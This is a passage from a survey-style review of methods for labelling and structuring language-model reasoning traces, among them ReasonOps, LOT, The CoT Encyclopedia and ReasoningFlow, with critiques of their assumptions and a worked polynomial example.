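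Annotators can point to only some of these elements in a text. Logical coherence belongs to a whole argument rather than to any one passage. "Conceptual processing" means working with abstract ideas before putting them into words, so an annotator can only guess at it from the words that came afterwards. The comparison with people also uses only 54 recordings.

Chen and colleagues use seventeen categories in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. They applied them to 277,534 paragraphs of mathematical reasoning, of which people labelled 9,841. The scheme is most useful for reflection, which it splits into four:

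- checking the reasoning so far;
- asking what would have happened otherwise;
- finding the cause of a success or failure;
- changing the strategy in response.

Models did the first of these often and the others rarely, which helps explain why double-checking an answer achieved so little. DeepSeek-R1's later checks corrected a wrong answer in only five cases, and all five corrections were changes of format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. A scheme with one label for reflection would have recorded many instances without showing that most of them only repeated earlier reasoning.

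Chen and colleagues also took 62 cases in which the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each trace off after that answer, and prompted the model to look for causes, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 right. Because all 62 answers were wrong, the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It also doesn't separate the effects of the three kinds of reflection.

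*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (August 2026) uses only six labels, taken from a classification in education that ranks thinking by complexity: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. A language model labelled traces from seven reasoning models on 3,138 mathematics problems. In most of the models, remembering and understanding came first, applying dominated the middle, and evaluating increased towards the end. This pattern resembles ThinkARM's three phases even though the labels, problems and annotating model were different, so it is less likely to be a product of one guidebook.

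The two schemes still group the same steps differently. Under Bloom's taxonomy, repeating the question and recalling a theorem are both remembering, while paraphrasing the question is understanding. In ThinkARM, repeating and paraphrasing the question are both "Read", and recalling a theorem is "Analyze". Neither grouping is wrong, because Bloom's levels describe the kind of thinking involved and Schoenfeld's episodes describe its role in solving the problem.

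The Bloom scheme was also used outside mathematics, on 250 questions about whether an argument is logically valid and 250 about the order of adjectives in English. Applying was the dominant label in mathematics but stayed low in the adjective task, while analysing and understanding were prominent in the logic task. In all three areas, evaluating became more common towards the end of the traces.

### Are fixed labels rigid?

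ReasonOps describes earlier vocabularies as often "overfit to current models or domains". This is a fair criticism of word lists, since the Pensez counts show how much two models can differ in their use of a single word. It is also partly fair of ThinkARM, which ReasonOps doesn't cite, because ThinkARM covers only mathematics and some of its rules depend on particular phrases.

The charge is much weaker against Kargupta and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues do cite as an example of a vocabulary fixed in advance. That study covered more models than ReasonOps, nearly four times as many traces, and images and audio as well as text. Chen and colleagues, whom ReasonOps doesn't mention, tried their categories on programming problems and on a newer model, MiniMax-M2. In both tests, they confirmed a main finding that a larger share of the steps in correct traces recalled and organised earlier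 results. They had also found that guesses and analogies came later in DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces when the answer was wrong. This was also true for programming, but not for MiniMax-M2. That change counts in the scheme's favour, because a scheme that gave the same results for every model would be of little use.

A scheme can be applied everywhere, though, even where it fits poorly. ThinkARM gives every sentence one of eight labels, and the Bloom scheme gives every step one of six. Neither has a label for text that fits none of the others, so a poor fit shows up only as an odd percentage. Under the Bloom scheme, "remembering" accounted for 28% of the steps from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, at least twice the share in any other model. When the researchers read some of its traces, they found that it often ended by repeating its intended answer and the required format over and over. "Remembering"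 was the nearest available label, and the percentage alone could not distinguish this repetition from a heavy reliance on facts. "Creating" accounted for less than 1% of steps in every model, so on mathematics the scheme in effect had five labels.

In return, researchers get results that are easy to read and compare. ThinkARM, for example, showed how three methods for shortening traces affected the same small model. All three cut the length by almost half or more, but verification fell from 11.4% of tokens to 7.0% under one and only to 9.9% under another. A reader needs no special training to see that the first method reduced the share of verification more. Fixed labels also let researchers compare models with people, as Kargupta and colleagues did, because the same definitions can apply to both.

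The comparisons only hold within one scheme. Three schemes measure how much DeepSeek-R1 checks itself on mathematics. In ThinkARM, 10% of the model's tokens are "Verify", in the Bloom scheme, 19% of its steps are "evaluating", and in the scheme by Chen and colleagues, about 22–23% of its paragraphs contain reflection. The problems, units and definitions all differ, so these numbers can't show which scheme is most accurate.

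Labels from human psychology also carry the assumption that models do the same kinds of things as people. Chen and colleagues explicitly avoid this assumption and treat human thought only as a template for describing the text, but the template still determines what annotators look for. Researchers have added labels to these lists, such as "Monitor", "Answer" and *Apriel-Reasoner*'s "forward reasoning" and "other", but only after noticing that the existing ones didn't fit. A poor fit is easy to miss when a language model labels hundreds of thousands of sentences.

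## Deriving labels from the traces themselves

Researchers can also look for patterns in the traces first and name them afterwards. Each label then comes from something in the text, so the labels should be less likely to fit poorly than a list borrowed from psychology.

Social scientists have long derived labels from their data by hand. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) did the same with programming traces in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*. They read 48 traces in four rounds, revised their labels after each round, and stopped when they found no repeated pattern that needed a new label. They ended with six labels: sensemaking, diagnosis, strategy formation, verification, revision and closure. Diagnosis, the search for the cause of a fault, made up 46% of the units when models fixed bugs and none when they wrote new code. A scheme based on mathematics could easily have missed diagnosis.

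Annotation was slow, and the labels were harder to apply than a trial had suggested. In that trial, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on 92 new units. Two of them reached only 0.57 on the main sample of 3,943 units, even though Huang and colleagues had left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens to keep the workload manageable. Many reasoning traces are several times that length, which is why other researchers have tried to automate the search for labels.

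### The ReasonOps pipeline

Lee, Queen and Zou automated nearly all of it. ReasonOps works in six steps:

1. **Collect traces.** The corpus has 44,662 traces from 12 models in six families, answering questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.
2. **Find recurring sentence openings.** A program takes the first three words of every sentence, ignoring capitals, numbers and symbols. An opening counts as a pivot if it occurs in at least 100 traces and at least three benchmarks, and if all three words are among the 2,000 commonest in the corpus. This leaves 5,464 pivots.
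3. **Turn each pivot into an embedding.** A small language model does this from the three words alone, without the rest of the sentence.
4. **Group the embeddings.** An algorithm called K-means places a chosen number of centre points among them, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, and moves the centres until the groups settle. Lee, Queen and Zou kept seven groups, the number that agreed best with a language model's judgements.
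5. **Name the groups.** A language model sees the 12 commonest openings in each group and five example units, and writes a name and a description.
6. **Label the traces.** A new unit starts wherever a sentence opens with a pivot, and a dictionary gives the label for that pivot. Any other sentence joins the unit before it.

The filters in step 2 remove phrases about the subject matter. "The double bond" opens many sentences about chemistry, but it describes a molecule, not a move in the reasoning. When Lee, Queen and Zou lowered the minimum from 100 traces to 50, many such phrases passed the filters. Varying the permitted vocabulary between 1,500 and 3,000 words made little difference.

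Deriving the labels takes under five minutes of computing, and applying them to all 44,662 traces takes under two. By comparison, ReasoningFlow, which also records links, cost roughly $2 per trace.

ReasonOps calls its seven labels operators:

| Operator | What it is meant to mark | Frequent openings |
|---|---|---|
| INITIATING | The start of a new operation | "let me think", "let me check", "let me verify" |
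| QUALIFYING | A caveat or complication | "hmm", "but the problem", "but let me" |
| GROUNDING | An appeal to facts or given information | "I need to", "the question is", "looking at" |
| INFERRING | A conclusion from earlier steps | "so the answer", "thus final answer", "yes" |
| HYPOTHESIZING | A tentative or conditional idea | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if", "so perhaps" |
| BACKTRACKING | A possible error and a fresh start | "wait", "wait no", "wait let me" |
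| CONSTRAINING | A condition that the solution must meet | "we need to", "now we need", "so we need" |

All seven operators occur in every model and benchmark, which Lee, Queen and Zou take as a sign that extended reasoning has a common structure. But their method makes this result likely. A phrase found in only one or two benchmarks could not become a pivot, and each operator covers about 780 pivots on average, so it would be surprising if a benchmark contained none of an operator's pivots.

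Programming traces contain proportionally more CONSTRAINING, which makes sense for tasks that begin with a specification. Traces on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, contain proportionally more HYPOTHESIZING and QUALIFYING than the rest.

### Labels that depend on three words

Lee, Queen and Zou object to arbitrary syntactic units, but the first three words of a sentence are also a syntactic feature. Earlier word counts looked for particular words anywhere in the text, whereas ReasonOps looks for 5,464 phrases only at the start of a sentence. Its list is much richer, and a program found the phrases instead of a person, but the label still depends on the wording.

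A pronoun can change the label. "I need to" is among the most common openings for GROUNDING, and "we need to" is among the most common for CONSTRAINING. "I need to find x" and "We need to find x" do the same thing but get different operators. Lee, Queen and Zou report that the Kimi models use a lot of CONSTRAINING, while the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini use a lot of GROUNDING. Some of this difference could be a preference for one pronoun over the other, which may also help explain why a classifier can identify a model from its operators and opening phrases.

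The grouping also merges openings that Lee, Queen and Zou say it distinguishes. They write that the embeddings correctly separate "let me think" from "let me verify", but their table lists both under INITIATING. They also say that three-word pivots separate "wait", "wait no" and "wait let me" into backtracking, rejection and correction, but all three pivots get the label BACKTRACKING.

As a result, there is no operator for verification, although nearly every scheme in the previous section has a label for it. This also makes the order of operators harder to interpret. BACKTRACKING most often leads to INITIATING, which Lee, Queen and Zou describe as a correction followed by a fresh attempt. But "Wait. Let me check" would produce the same sequence even though it is only a check.

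A lookup also ignores context. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which labels sentences and clauses with six behaviours, instead gives a language model the full trace for every label. It explains that the same equation may be a new result, a remembered fact or a repetition of an earlier step. In those cases, neither the sentence's first three words nor the whole sentence would be enough to choose the label.

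### The polynomial trace in seven operators

Lee, Queen and Zou present the polynomial trace as a representative example of their labelling. ReasonOps divides its 18 sentences into 14 units. Nine of the labels are at least defensible by the operators' own descriptions, and five are not:

| Opening | What the unit does | ReasonOps label | Operator that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so I" | Restates the task | INFERRING | GROUNDING |
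| "Hmm, I remember" | Recalls the rational root theorem | HYPOTHESIZING | GROUNDING |
| "Therefore, the possible" | Concludes that the candidates are the factors of −14 | HYPOTHESIZING | INFERRING |
| "Now, we have" | Reports that the polynomial has been factored | CONSTRAINING | INFERRING or GROUNDING |
| "Therefore, the only" | Gives the final answer | QUALIFYING | INFERRING |

The two sentences that begin with "Therefore" both draw conclusions, but they have different labels, and neither label is INFERRING. The third word may be the reason, since "possible" often appears in tentative statements and "only" in restrictions, and an embedding of three words contains little other information.

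Verification is spread across three operators. In the trace, the model's decision to double-check its arithmetic is labeled BACKTRACKING, and the step where it recomputes the sum for 1 is labeled GROUNDING, like the original calculation. If the model had introduced the check with "Let me verify", that sentence would have been labeled INITIATING. Counting checks would therefore require looking in all three operators, each of which also contains other steps.

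The stated rule for starting a unit does not fully explain the example either. Without their numbers and symbols, "So x=1 is a root" and "So x=−2 is another integer root" have the same first three words, but only the second begins a new unit. The printed trace may be shortened, since it refers to tests of other candidates that it doesn't contain.

Nine of the 14 labels (64%) were suitable, which is not far below the 70–76% of units on which language-model judges agreed with the lookup. This example is therefore probably not unusually bad, though one trace is too few to estimate an error rate.

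### One label for rechecking and starting over

The name BACKTRACKING suggests that a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. Lee, Queen and Zou tested how often this happens in traces on GPQA. They sampled 1,294 BACKTRACKING events across models and across right and wrong answers, along with 192 HYPOTHESIZING events for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each trace with the event marked and judged how much of the solution the model was reconsidering:

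| Scope | Example | BACKTRACKING | HYPOTHESIZING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one calculation, fact or claim | Correcting 3 × 7 from 18 to 21 | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| Sub-problem: one case or branch | Reconsidering case 2 | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Global: the whole method | Giving up one method in mechanics and trying energy conservation | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Most BACKTRACKING therefore does not go back very far. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that models often recheck their work but seldom change strategy in response. Changes of strategy may be more common outside GPQA, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, because a model writing a long proof or program has more opportunity to abandon a method. Lee, Queen and Zou also do not describe any human check of the judge's decisions.

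The study is useful but reveals a weakness in the labels. About 21 of the 1,294 events were changes of method, and the operator sequence doesn't distinguish them from the roughly 1,105 local rechecks. A researcher studying how models recover from a bad plan would have to find those 21 another way. HYPOTHESIZING doesn't help, because its events have nearly the same distribution. In the polynomial trace, the decision to try another approach is labelled HYPOTHESIZING, while the two BACKTRACKING units contain a recheck and an objection.

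Even the three scopes don't separate a recheck that finds a mistake from one that confirms the earlier result, because "local" covers both. The introduction used these two cases to show what a single label for checking would miss, so by its own standard ReasonOps is not expressive enough here. To recover the scope, Lee, Queen and Zou also had to have a language model read the whole trace, which is the expensive step that the dictionary was meant to avoid.

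### Labels from comparing two models

A language model can also read the traces and propose labels. *TRACES*, the work on stopping early, used GPT-4o-mini to identify types of steps in 100 mathematical traces, then merged overlapping suggestions by hand into 13 types, such as recalling a definition or stating a final conclusion.

*Your thoughts tell who you are* goes further and lets the list grow until it can tell two models apart. The method is called LOT, for "LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy":

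1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads one trace from each of two reasoning models answering the same question, and describes how they differ. It sees invented names such as "Omelet", so that it can't rely on what it already knows about the models.
2. It searches other traces for the features it has described. It either notes whether each feature is present or labels every sentence, so that the features can be counted.
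3. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict from these notes which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the language model reads that pair and proposes further features.

The process ends after 20 rounds without a new feature, or when it reaches a limit on the number of traces.

The researchers applied LOT to 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and code. It identified the source with 80–100% accuracy when the two models differed substantially in size, in the base model they came from, or in the subject they had been trained on. For models of different sizes, they compared it with three alternatives:

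- showing the language model some labelled traces and asking it to classify new ones, which LOT beat by 23.8% on average;
- having the language model write classification rules from a batch of traces, which LOT beat by 19.6%;
- using the four behaviours chosen by Gandhi and colleagues, which LOT beat by 11.7%.

Some of LOT's success comes from counting behaviours, which in one test helped more than new labels did. The test used GPQA and two models, AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. When the notes recorded only whether each of the four fixed behaviours was present, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. When the notes counted them, accuracy rose to 93%. LOT's own features gave 75% when only their presence was recorded and 100% when they were counted.

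The new labels are still the best argument for the method, because some of them describe behaviours that few people would have thought to list in advance. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B sometimes "visualise" a molecule by writing out its structural formula. Seed-Coder-8B, a model trained to reason about code, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the questions in a mathematics set. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checks that its answer has the required format. LOT gives this checking its own label, whereas the Bloom scheme counted similar repetition by the closely related Phi-4-Reasoning as "remembering".

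ReasonOps could not have produced most of these labels. Its filters exclude phrases specific to one subject, so writing out a molecule would at best fall under a general operator. A vocabulary that works across all subjects has to leave out such details, but they may be what an investigator most wants to know about a particular model.

LOT stops once it can separate two models, so it may miss other differences between them. Its goal also doesn't require it to describe what the models have in common. For example, if both models check their work equally often, checking may never become a label.

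### Restyling the smaller Qwen3 models

The LOT researchers also tested whether the differences they found affect performance. They compared Qwen3-32B with smaller models from the same family on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The larger model more reliably recalled relevant knowledge and checked that a method suited the problem, while the smaller ones more often repeated the same evaluation or switched between theories. In the traces of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, checking whether a method applied was associated with right answers, and repeating an evaluation with wrong ones.

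The researchers could not simply tell the smaller models to reason differently, because these models did not reliably follow instructions about their reasoning. Most of the models in the study failed even when asked to begin with the sentence "I am a large language model." The researchers therefore edited the traces indirectly. Each model summarised its own trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps according to the associations, expanded the list into a full trace, and then answered from the new trace.

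Accuracy rose by 3.3–5.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, averaged over ten runs. The edited traces also did better than traces that the models had summarised and expanded without editing, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain. For Qwen3-1.7B, the edited traces did better than the unedited expansions but worse than the originals, because summarising had badly damaged them.

This is fairly good evidence that LOT's features matter for performance and not just for identifying a model, but it is weaker evidence that *style* matters. To add a step that checks whether a formula applies, a model has to work out whether it does, so the edited trace may contain new reasoning about the problem as well as a different presentation.

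### Labels as pairs of opposites

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, combined a language model's suggestions with clustering. GPT-4o read responses from three reasoning models on three benchmarks and suggested ways to classify each one, always as a choice between two opposites. This produced 4,057 criteria, many of them near-duplicates. An algorithm then grouped the criteria by the similarity of their embeddings and chose the most central one in each group, leaving six:

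| Criterion | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Scope of approach | Focused | Broad |
| Reasoning type | Inductive | Deductive |
| Idea development | Sequential | Parallel |
| Verification focus | Driven by data | Driven by a hypothesis |
| Clarification approach | Iterative | Immediate |

GPT-4o wrote a definition with examples for each side, used these to classify every response, and could combine the results in a written report.

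Each label applies to the whole response, so the method doesn't require dividing the trace. But the labels don't show where in the response something happened. A response that starts broadly and later narrows to one idea has to be labeled either focused or broad. Ozeki and colleagues used labels of this kind, and their annotators agreed poorly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues had four people evaluate the results on 100 responses, 25 each. They judged the method's output reasonable in 92–97% of cases, depending on the stage, compared with only 51% for an analysis using Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours. Only one person judged each response, so the study couldn't measure agreement between judges. The question was also easy to answer "yes" to, because a broad description may seem reasonable without being the best one.

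The comparison with the four behaviours has another weakness. GPT-4o labelled about 70% of the responses as containing backward chaining, but only 25–30% as containing verification. These figures are hard to believe, because other studies find that models check themselves constantly in long reasoning traces. GPT-4o may have misapplied the definitions, in which case some of the low score reflects annotation errors rather than flaws in the list of behaviours.

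The six criteria revealed differences that the four behaviours barely showed. In one experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics questions, either with or without multiple-choice options. The format changed the reasoning far more than the subject of the training questions did. Models trained without options wrote "wait" an average of 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 times for models trained with options.

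They also used the criteria to steer models on questions that a model had first got wrong or answered unsafely. A second attempt without instructions fixed 10.1–46.7% of these, depending on the benchmark. Telling the model to follow the strategy predicted to work best for that question fixed 17.5–68.5%. The strategies seem to help, but they retried only failures, so the experiment doesn't show how many good answers the same instructions would have spoiled.

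### Labels from a model's activations

Other researchers look for groups in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each average using only a few components from a short list. Each component became a category, and a language model read sentences that strongly activated the component and named the category.

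This avoids ReasonOps' dependence on opening words, since activations can reflect the rest of the sentence and what came before it. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a similar method and reports finding behaviours that people had not labelled. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't provide. Venhoff and colleagues derived a separate list of 5 to 15 categories for each of nine models, so the lists don't form a common vocabulary.

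### What induction gains and what it makes harder

These methods derive their labels from quite different material:

| Method | What receives a label | Number of labels | Derived separately for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonOps | Stretch of text from one pivot to the next | 7 | The whole corpus |
| LOT | Sentence or whole trace | About 18 in one test | Each pair of models and each dataset |
| *The CoT Encyclopedia* | Whole response | 6 pairs | Each set of benchmarks |
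| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence | 5–15 | Each model |
| Huang and colleagues | Paragraph, or part of a long one | 6 | Programming tasks |

The main advantage of deriving labels from the traces is that researchers can start without a theory of reasoning and find behaviours that no theory would have suggested. Automation also makes it practical to repeat the search whenever new models appear.

Prior ideas still influence the labels, though. LOT gives the language model Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours as examples, but tells it not to limit itself to these. *The CoT Encyclopedia* requires every criterion to be a pair of opposites. In ReasonOps, people chose the filters, and a language model supplied names such as "backtracking" that were already common in the literature. Even if the groups come from the data, a familiar name can suggest a meaning that the group doesn't have.

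Another corpus might also not produce the same labels. Lee, Queen and Zou had a language model rename their seven groups 30 times, using different example units each time. They then measured the similarity between embeddings of the descriptions, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.66 for descriptions of the same group, 0.57 for descriptions of a random mixture of units, and 0.47 for descriptions of different groups. The names are therefore more consistent than chance would explain. But the groups stayed fixed, so the test can't show whether new traces would produce the same seven.

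The LOT researchers repeated their whole procedure on the same data. Five runs comparing one pair of models on one dataset produced 93 features, which fell into 17 themes. Eleven of the themes appeared in at least four runs. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one autoencoder five times, and 93.3% of its components matched from one run to another. These results show good repeatability, but they don't show whether the labels would hold on a different corpus.

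*The CoT Encyclopedia* found criteria that only partly carried over between domains. When Lee, Kim and colleagues moved from problem-solving to safety benchmarks, they got new criteria, such as whether a response discussed a sensitive subject openly or censored it. On a benchmark of user requests, one criterion was how the model understood the user. These additions are sensible, and a fixed list might have missed them. But nobody can compare a model's "censorship" score on a safety benchmark with its score on mathematics, where the criterion doesn't exist.

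Comparing results between studies is harder still. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that three R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters reasoned in very similar ways, while LOT distinguished the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest with 80–93% accuracy. Size may matter more in one family than in the other, but the results could differ even if the families behaved alike, because the first study's six criteria describe a response in broad terms, while LOT looks specifically for differences between two models.

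Researchers can avoid some of this by deriving a list once and then keeping it fixed, as ReasonOps does with its dictionary. This makes results comparable across studies, but the list becomes another vocabulary fixed in advance. If a new model starts sentences with phrases that aren't in the dictionary, those sentences join the previous unit and take its label, and the output doesn't show that this happened. Running the pipeline again would capture the new phrases, but it could also move old ones into different operators.

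LOT's instructions for labelling sentences say to mark a sentence "Not in Taxonomy" if it matches none of the features. ThinkARM, the Bloom scheme and ReasonOps have no equivalent, but any fixed list could add one. A rise in the share of such sentences would be a sign that the list no longer suited the model or subject, and researchers could look for new labels in those sentences first.

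## Recording how steps depend on one another

In the polynomial trace, the model finds the roots 1 and −2, then double-checks by recomputing only the sum for 1. ThinkARM would give this passage the same labels if the model had recomputed the sum for −2 instead. The labels show that the model checked something, but not which claim. In their 2025 preview of ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues raised this objection to schemes that only search for words or classify behaviours.

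Assumptions cause a similar problem. To prove that no perfect square has the form 4n + 3, a model may assume that one does and work towards a contradiction. Every step in between depends on that assumption, and some are intentionally false. A list of labels can mark the sentence that introduces the assumption, but anyone grading the steps also needs to know which later ones depend on it.

### Entailment trees

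Researchers recorded links between steps before reasoning models existed. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees that explain the answers to grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators built the trees from short factual sentences. Each tree has known facts at the bottom and the answer at the top. Every statement in between must be one that a person would typically infer from the statements directly below it.

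These trees are small. *METGEN* (2022), which generates them automatically, gives an average of 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps per tree. By comparison, the ReasoningFlow graphs for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B average 456 nodes on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

A bigger obstacle than size is that an entailment tree can't represent plans or doubts, because statements like "Let me try another approach" and "Hmm, that seems off" don't follow from any earlier fact. It also can't represent a wrong step that the model later corrects.

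### Four stages

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, described the overall shape of a trace instead. They read DeepSeek-R1's traces by hand and found four stages:

1. **Problem definition:** the model restates the goal, often ending with "I need to find".
2. **Bloom cycle:** it splits the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. This is usually the longest cycle.
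3. **Reconstruction cycles:** it reconsiders what it did, sometimes many times.
4. **Final decision:** it expresses confidence and gives its answer.

GPT-4o then labelled 400 traces from four kinds of task, including mathematics, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests, and the researchers inspected the results. DeepSeek-R1 spent about the same time defining the problem in every task. Most of the difference in trace length came from reconstruction.

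The stages capture little of what happens during that reconstruction. In one example, the model has to work out how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. It first gets 720, which is right. It then gets 240 in cycle 2, 240 again in cycle 13, and 480 in cycle 20. All three later attempts are labeled "reconstruction", although only the one in cycle 13 agrees with an earlier result.

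Marjanović and colleagues distinguish new approaches from "rumination", in which the model returns to an approach it has already examined. But they measure rumination by repeated five-word sequences and by how varied the vocabulary is, so they could miss reworded repetition. Their scheme also has no separate stage for a short check in the middle of the bloom cycle. The stages may not suit every model either. Qwen3 reasons much like DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, follows a very different pattern.

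### Trees of attempts

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, turn each trace into a tree. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises the trace as a sketch with numbered steps.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cue words.
3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps in the sketch.
4. It labels each thought by its relation to the one before: continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
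5. A program builds the tree. If a thought belongs to a later step than the previous thought, it becomes that thought's child. Otherwise, the program returns to the most recent thought at the preceding step and starts a new branch there.

The trees contain useful information about how a model worked. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from them whether an answer was right. Across five reasoning models, its predictions were on average 5.6 percentage points more accurate than predictions based only on the trace's length. The gain was 7–15 points on MMLU-Pro but less than 2 on programming problems, where length was already a good predictor.

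However, the program chooses a thought's parent by position rather than content. For the polynomial, the sketch might be to recall the theorem, test candidates, factor, and answer. The recheck of 1 belongs to the testing step, so the program would attach it to the theorem, beside the original test. The tree would show that the model had returned to testing, but not which candidate it tested again.

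*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using two layers. A tree places each partial solution below the one it builds on. A separate list records the order in which the model visited the partial solutions and labels each move as calculating, verifying or backtracking. *ReJump* represents a check as a jump back to a particular partial solution.

A puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12 illustrates this. Three models found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta found it directly, after which Claude stopped and Grok checked the result, while DeepSeek-R1 explored several other routes. Such differences can also help in choosing an answer. On this kind of puzzle, picking the one of QwQ-32B's three responses with the longest jumps between candidate solutions gave 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for a majority vote.

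Gemini 2.5 Pro builds the trees from the text. On the MATH-500 benchmark, people judged about 80% of its first attempts correct. On the 24 puzzles, its trees scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to the reference trees. That test was easier because Gemini had also written those traces from prepared trees, and people had corrected the results.

A tree still allows each step only one parent, while the final answer in the polynomial trace depends on two roots that the model found separately. ReJump could place −2 below 1, as part of a fuller solution, but that link would mean that 1 is a prerequisite for −2, which is a root whether or not 1 is. ReJump also has no labels for recalled facts, doubts or assumptions.

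### ReasoningFlow

ReasoningFlow allows a step to have any number of parents. Its structure is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here every arrow runs from earlier text to later text. Lee and colleagues use eight labels for the model's text, and a ninth, "Context", for the question or other text from the user:

| Node label | What the text does |
|---|---|
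| Planning | Announces what to do next |
| Reasoning | Derives something from earlier steps |
| Reflection | Gives an opinion or feeling about earlier steps |
| Fact | Recalls outside knowledge, such as a theorem |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step |
| Assumption | Introduces a premise that may not be true |
| Example | Illustrates a general idea |
| Conclusion | Answers the question, provisionally or finally |

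The 14 labels for links fall into four groups:

| Group | Link | From → to |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | Premise → result |
| | execute | Plan → step that carries it out |
| | restate | Original → repetition |
| | elaborate-fact | General fact → more specific fact |
| | exemplify | Idea → example |
| Plan | proceed | Reason for a plan → plan |
| | verify | Claim → plan to check it |
| | decompose | Plan → smaller part of the plan |
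| | backtrack | Plan → alternative plan |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | Step → opinion about it |
| Validate | support | Claim → same claim, derived independently |
| | attack | Claim → step that contradicts or corrects it |

Each node should link back to the smallest set of earlier nodes that a reader needs to judge it. Lee and colleagues add in their preview that these earlier nodes must explain every pronoun and symbol in the new node. If several earlier nodes have the same content, the annotator links to the one the text refers to, or to the earliest if the text doesn't refer to a specific one.

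The scheme separates opinions about a step from evidence for it. "Looks good" after a calculation gets a "positive" link, while a second calculation with the same result gets "support". In the seating problem, these links can record disagreements that the label "reconstruction" hides. If an annotator treats each total as a provisional Conclusion, the first 240 attacks 720, the second 240 supports the first and attacks 720, and 480 attacks all three earlier totals.

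A program can then search the graphs for patterns. The preview's search tool finds a completed check by looking for a claim, a plan connected to it by a "verify" link, and a later node that follows from the plan and supports or refutes the claim. Each match shows what the model checked and what it found.

The full version by Lee and colleagues contains 1,260 traces annotated by language models as well as the 31 labelled by hand. The 1,260 traces cover 252 questions from AIME, GPQA-Diamond and ArgKP, a collection of debate topics such as whether to ban flag burning. Five models answered each question: the reasoning models QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, and two models without reasoning training. Although the traces varied greatly in length, nodes had an average of only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links.

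### The polynomial trace as a graph

Applying ReasoningFlow's guide to the polynomial trace, with some short sentences merged, gives this graph. Node 0 is the question.

| Node | Content | Label | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the task | Restatement | restate from 0 |
| 2 | Recalls the rational root theorem | Fact | |
| 3 | The candidates are the factors of −14 | Reasoning | infer from 0 and 2 |
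| 4 | Decides to start with 1 and −1 | Planning | proceed from 3 |
| 5 | The sum for 1 is 0 | Reasoning | execute from 4, infer from 0 |
| 6 | 1 is a root | Reasoning | infer from 5 |
| 7 | −2 is a root | Reasoning | infer from 0 |
| 8 | Decides to double-check | Planning | verify from 6 |
| 9 | The sum for 1 is 0 again | Reasoning | execute from 8, infer from 0, support from 5 |
| 10 | An equation of degree four should have four roots | Fact | |
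| 11 | Perhaps the others aren't integers | Reasoning | infer from 6, 7 and 10 |
| 12 | Perhaps it missed something | Reflection | uncertain from 11 |
| 13 | Decides to try another approach | Planning | proceed from 12, backtrack from 4 |
| 14 | Factors the polynomial | Reasoning | execute from 13, infer from 0 and 6 |
| 15 | The only integer roots are 1 and −2 | Conclusion | infer from 6 and 7 |

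The check tests node 6, the claim that 1 is a root. The missing support for −2 is now visible, because node 7 links back only to the question and no check follows it. No later step uses the factoring in node 14, because the model never tests the remaining cubic for roots. Nodes 6 and 7 support the claim that 1 and −2 are roots, but nothing in the trace establishes that they are the *only* integer roots.

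Some of the links depend on judgement. The decision to double-check doesn't mention a particular root, so the "verify" link from node 6 relies on what the model does next. Another annotator might also link the factoring to the answer, because the answer comes directly after it and begins with "Therefore".

### Why schemes for ordinary prose don't fit

Linguists already had detailed ways of linking the parts of a text, such as Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1988. An annotator joins neighbouring clauses, then joins the resulting groups, until the whole text forms one tree. Links in such a tree can't cross, but in the polynomial graph the link from 6 to 14 crosses the link from 7 to 15, because the model uses one root in the factoring and returns to the other only in its answer.

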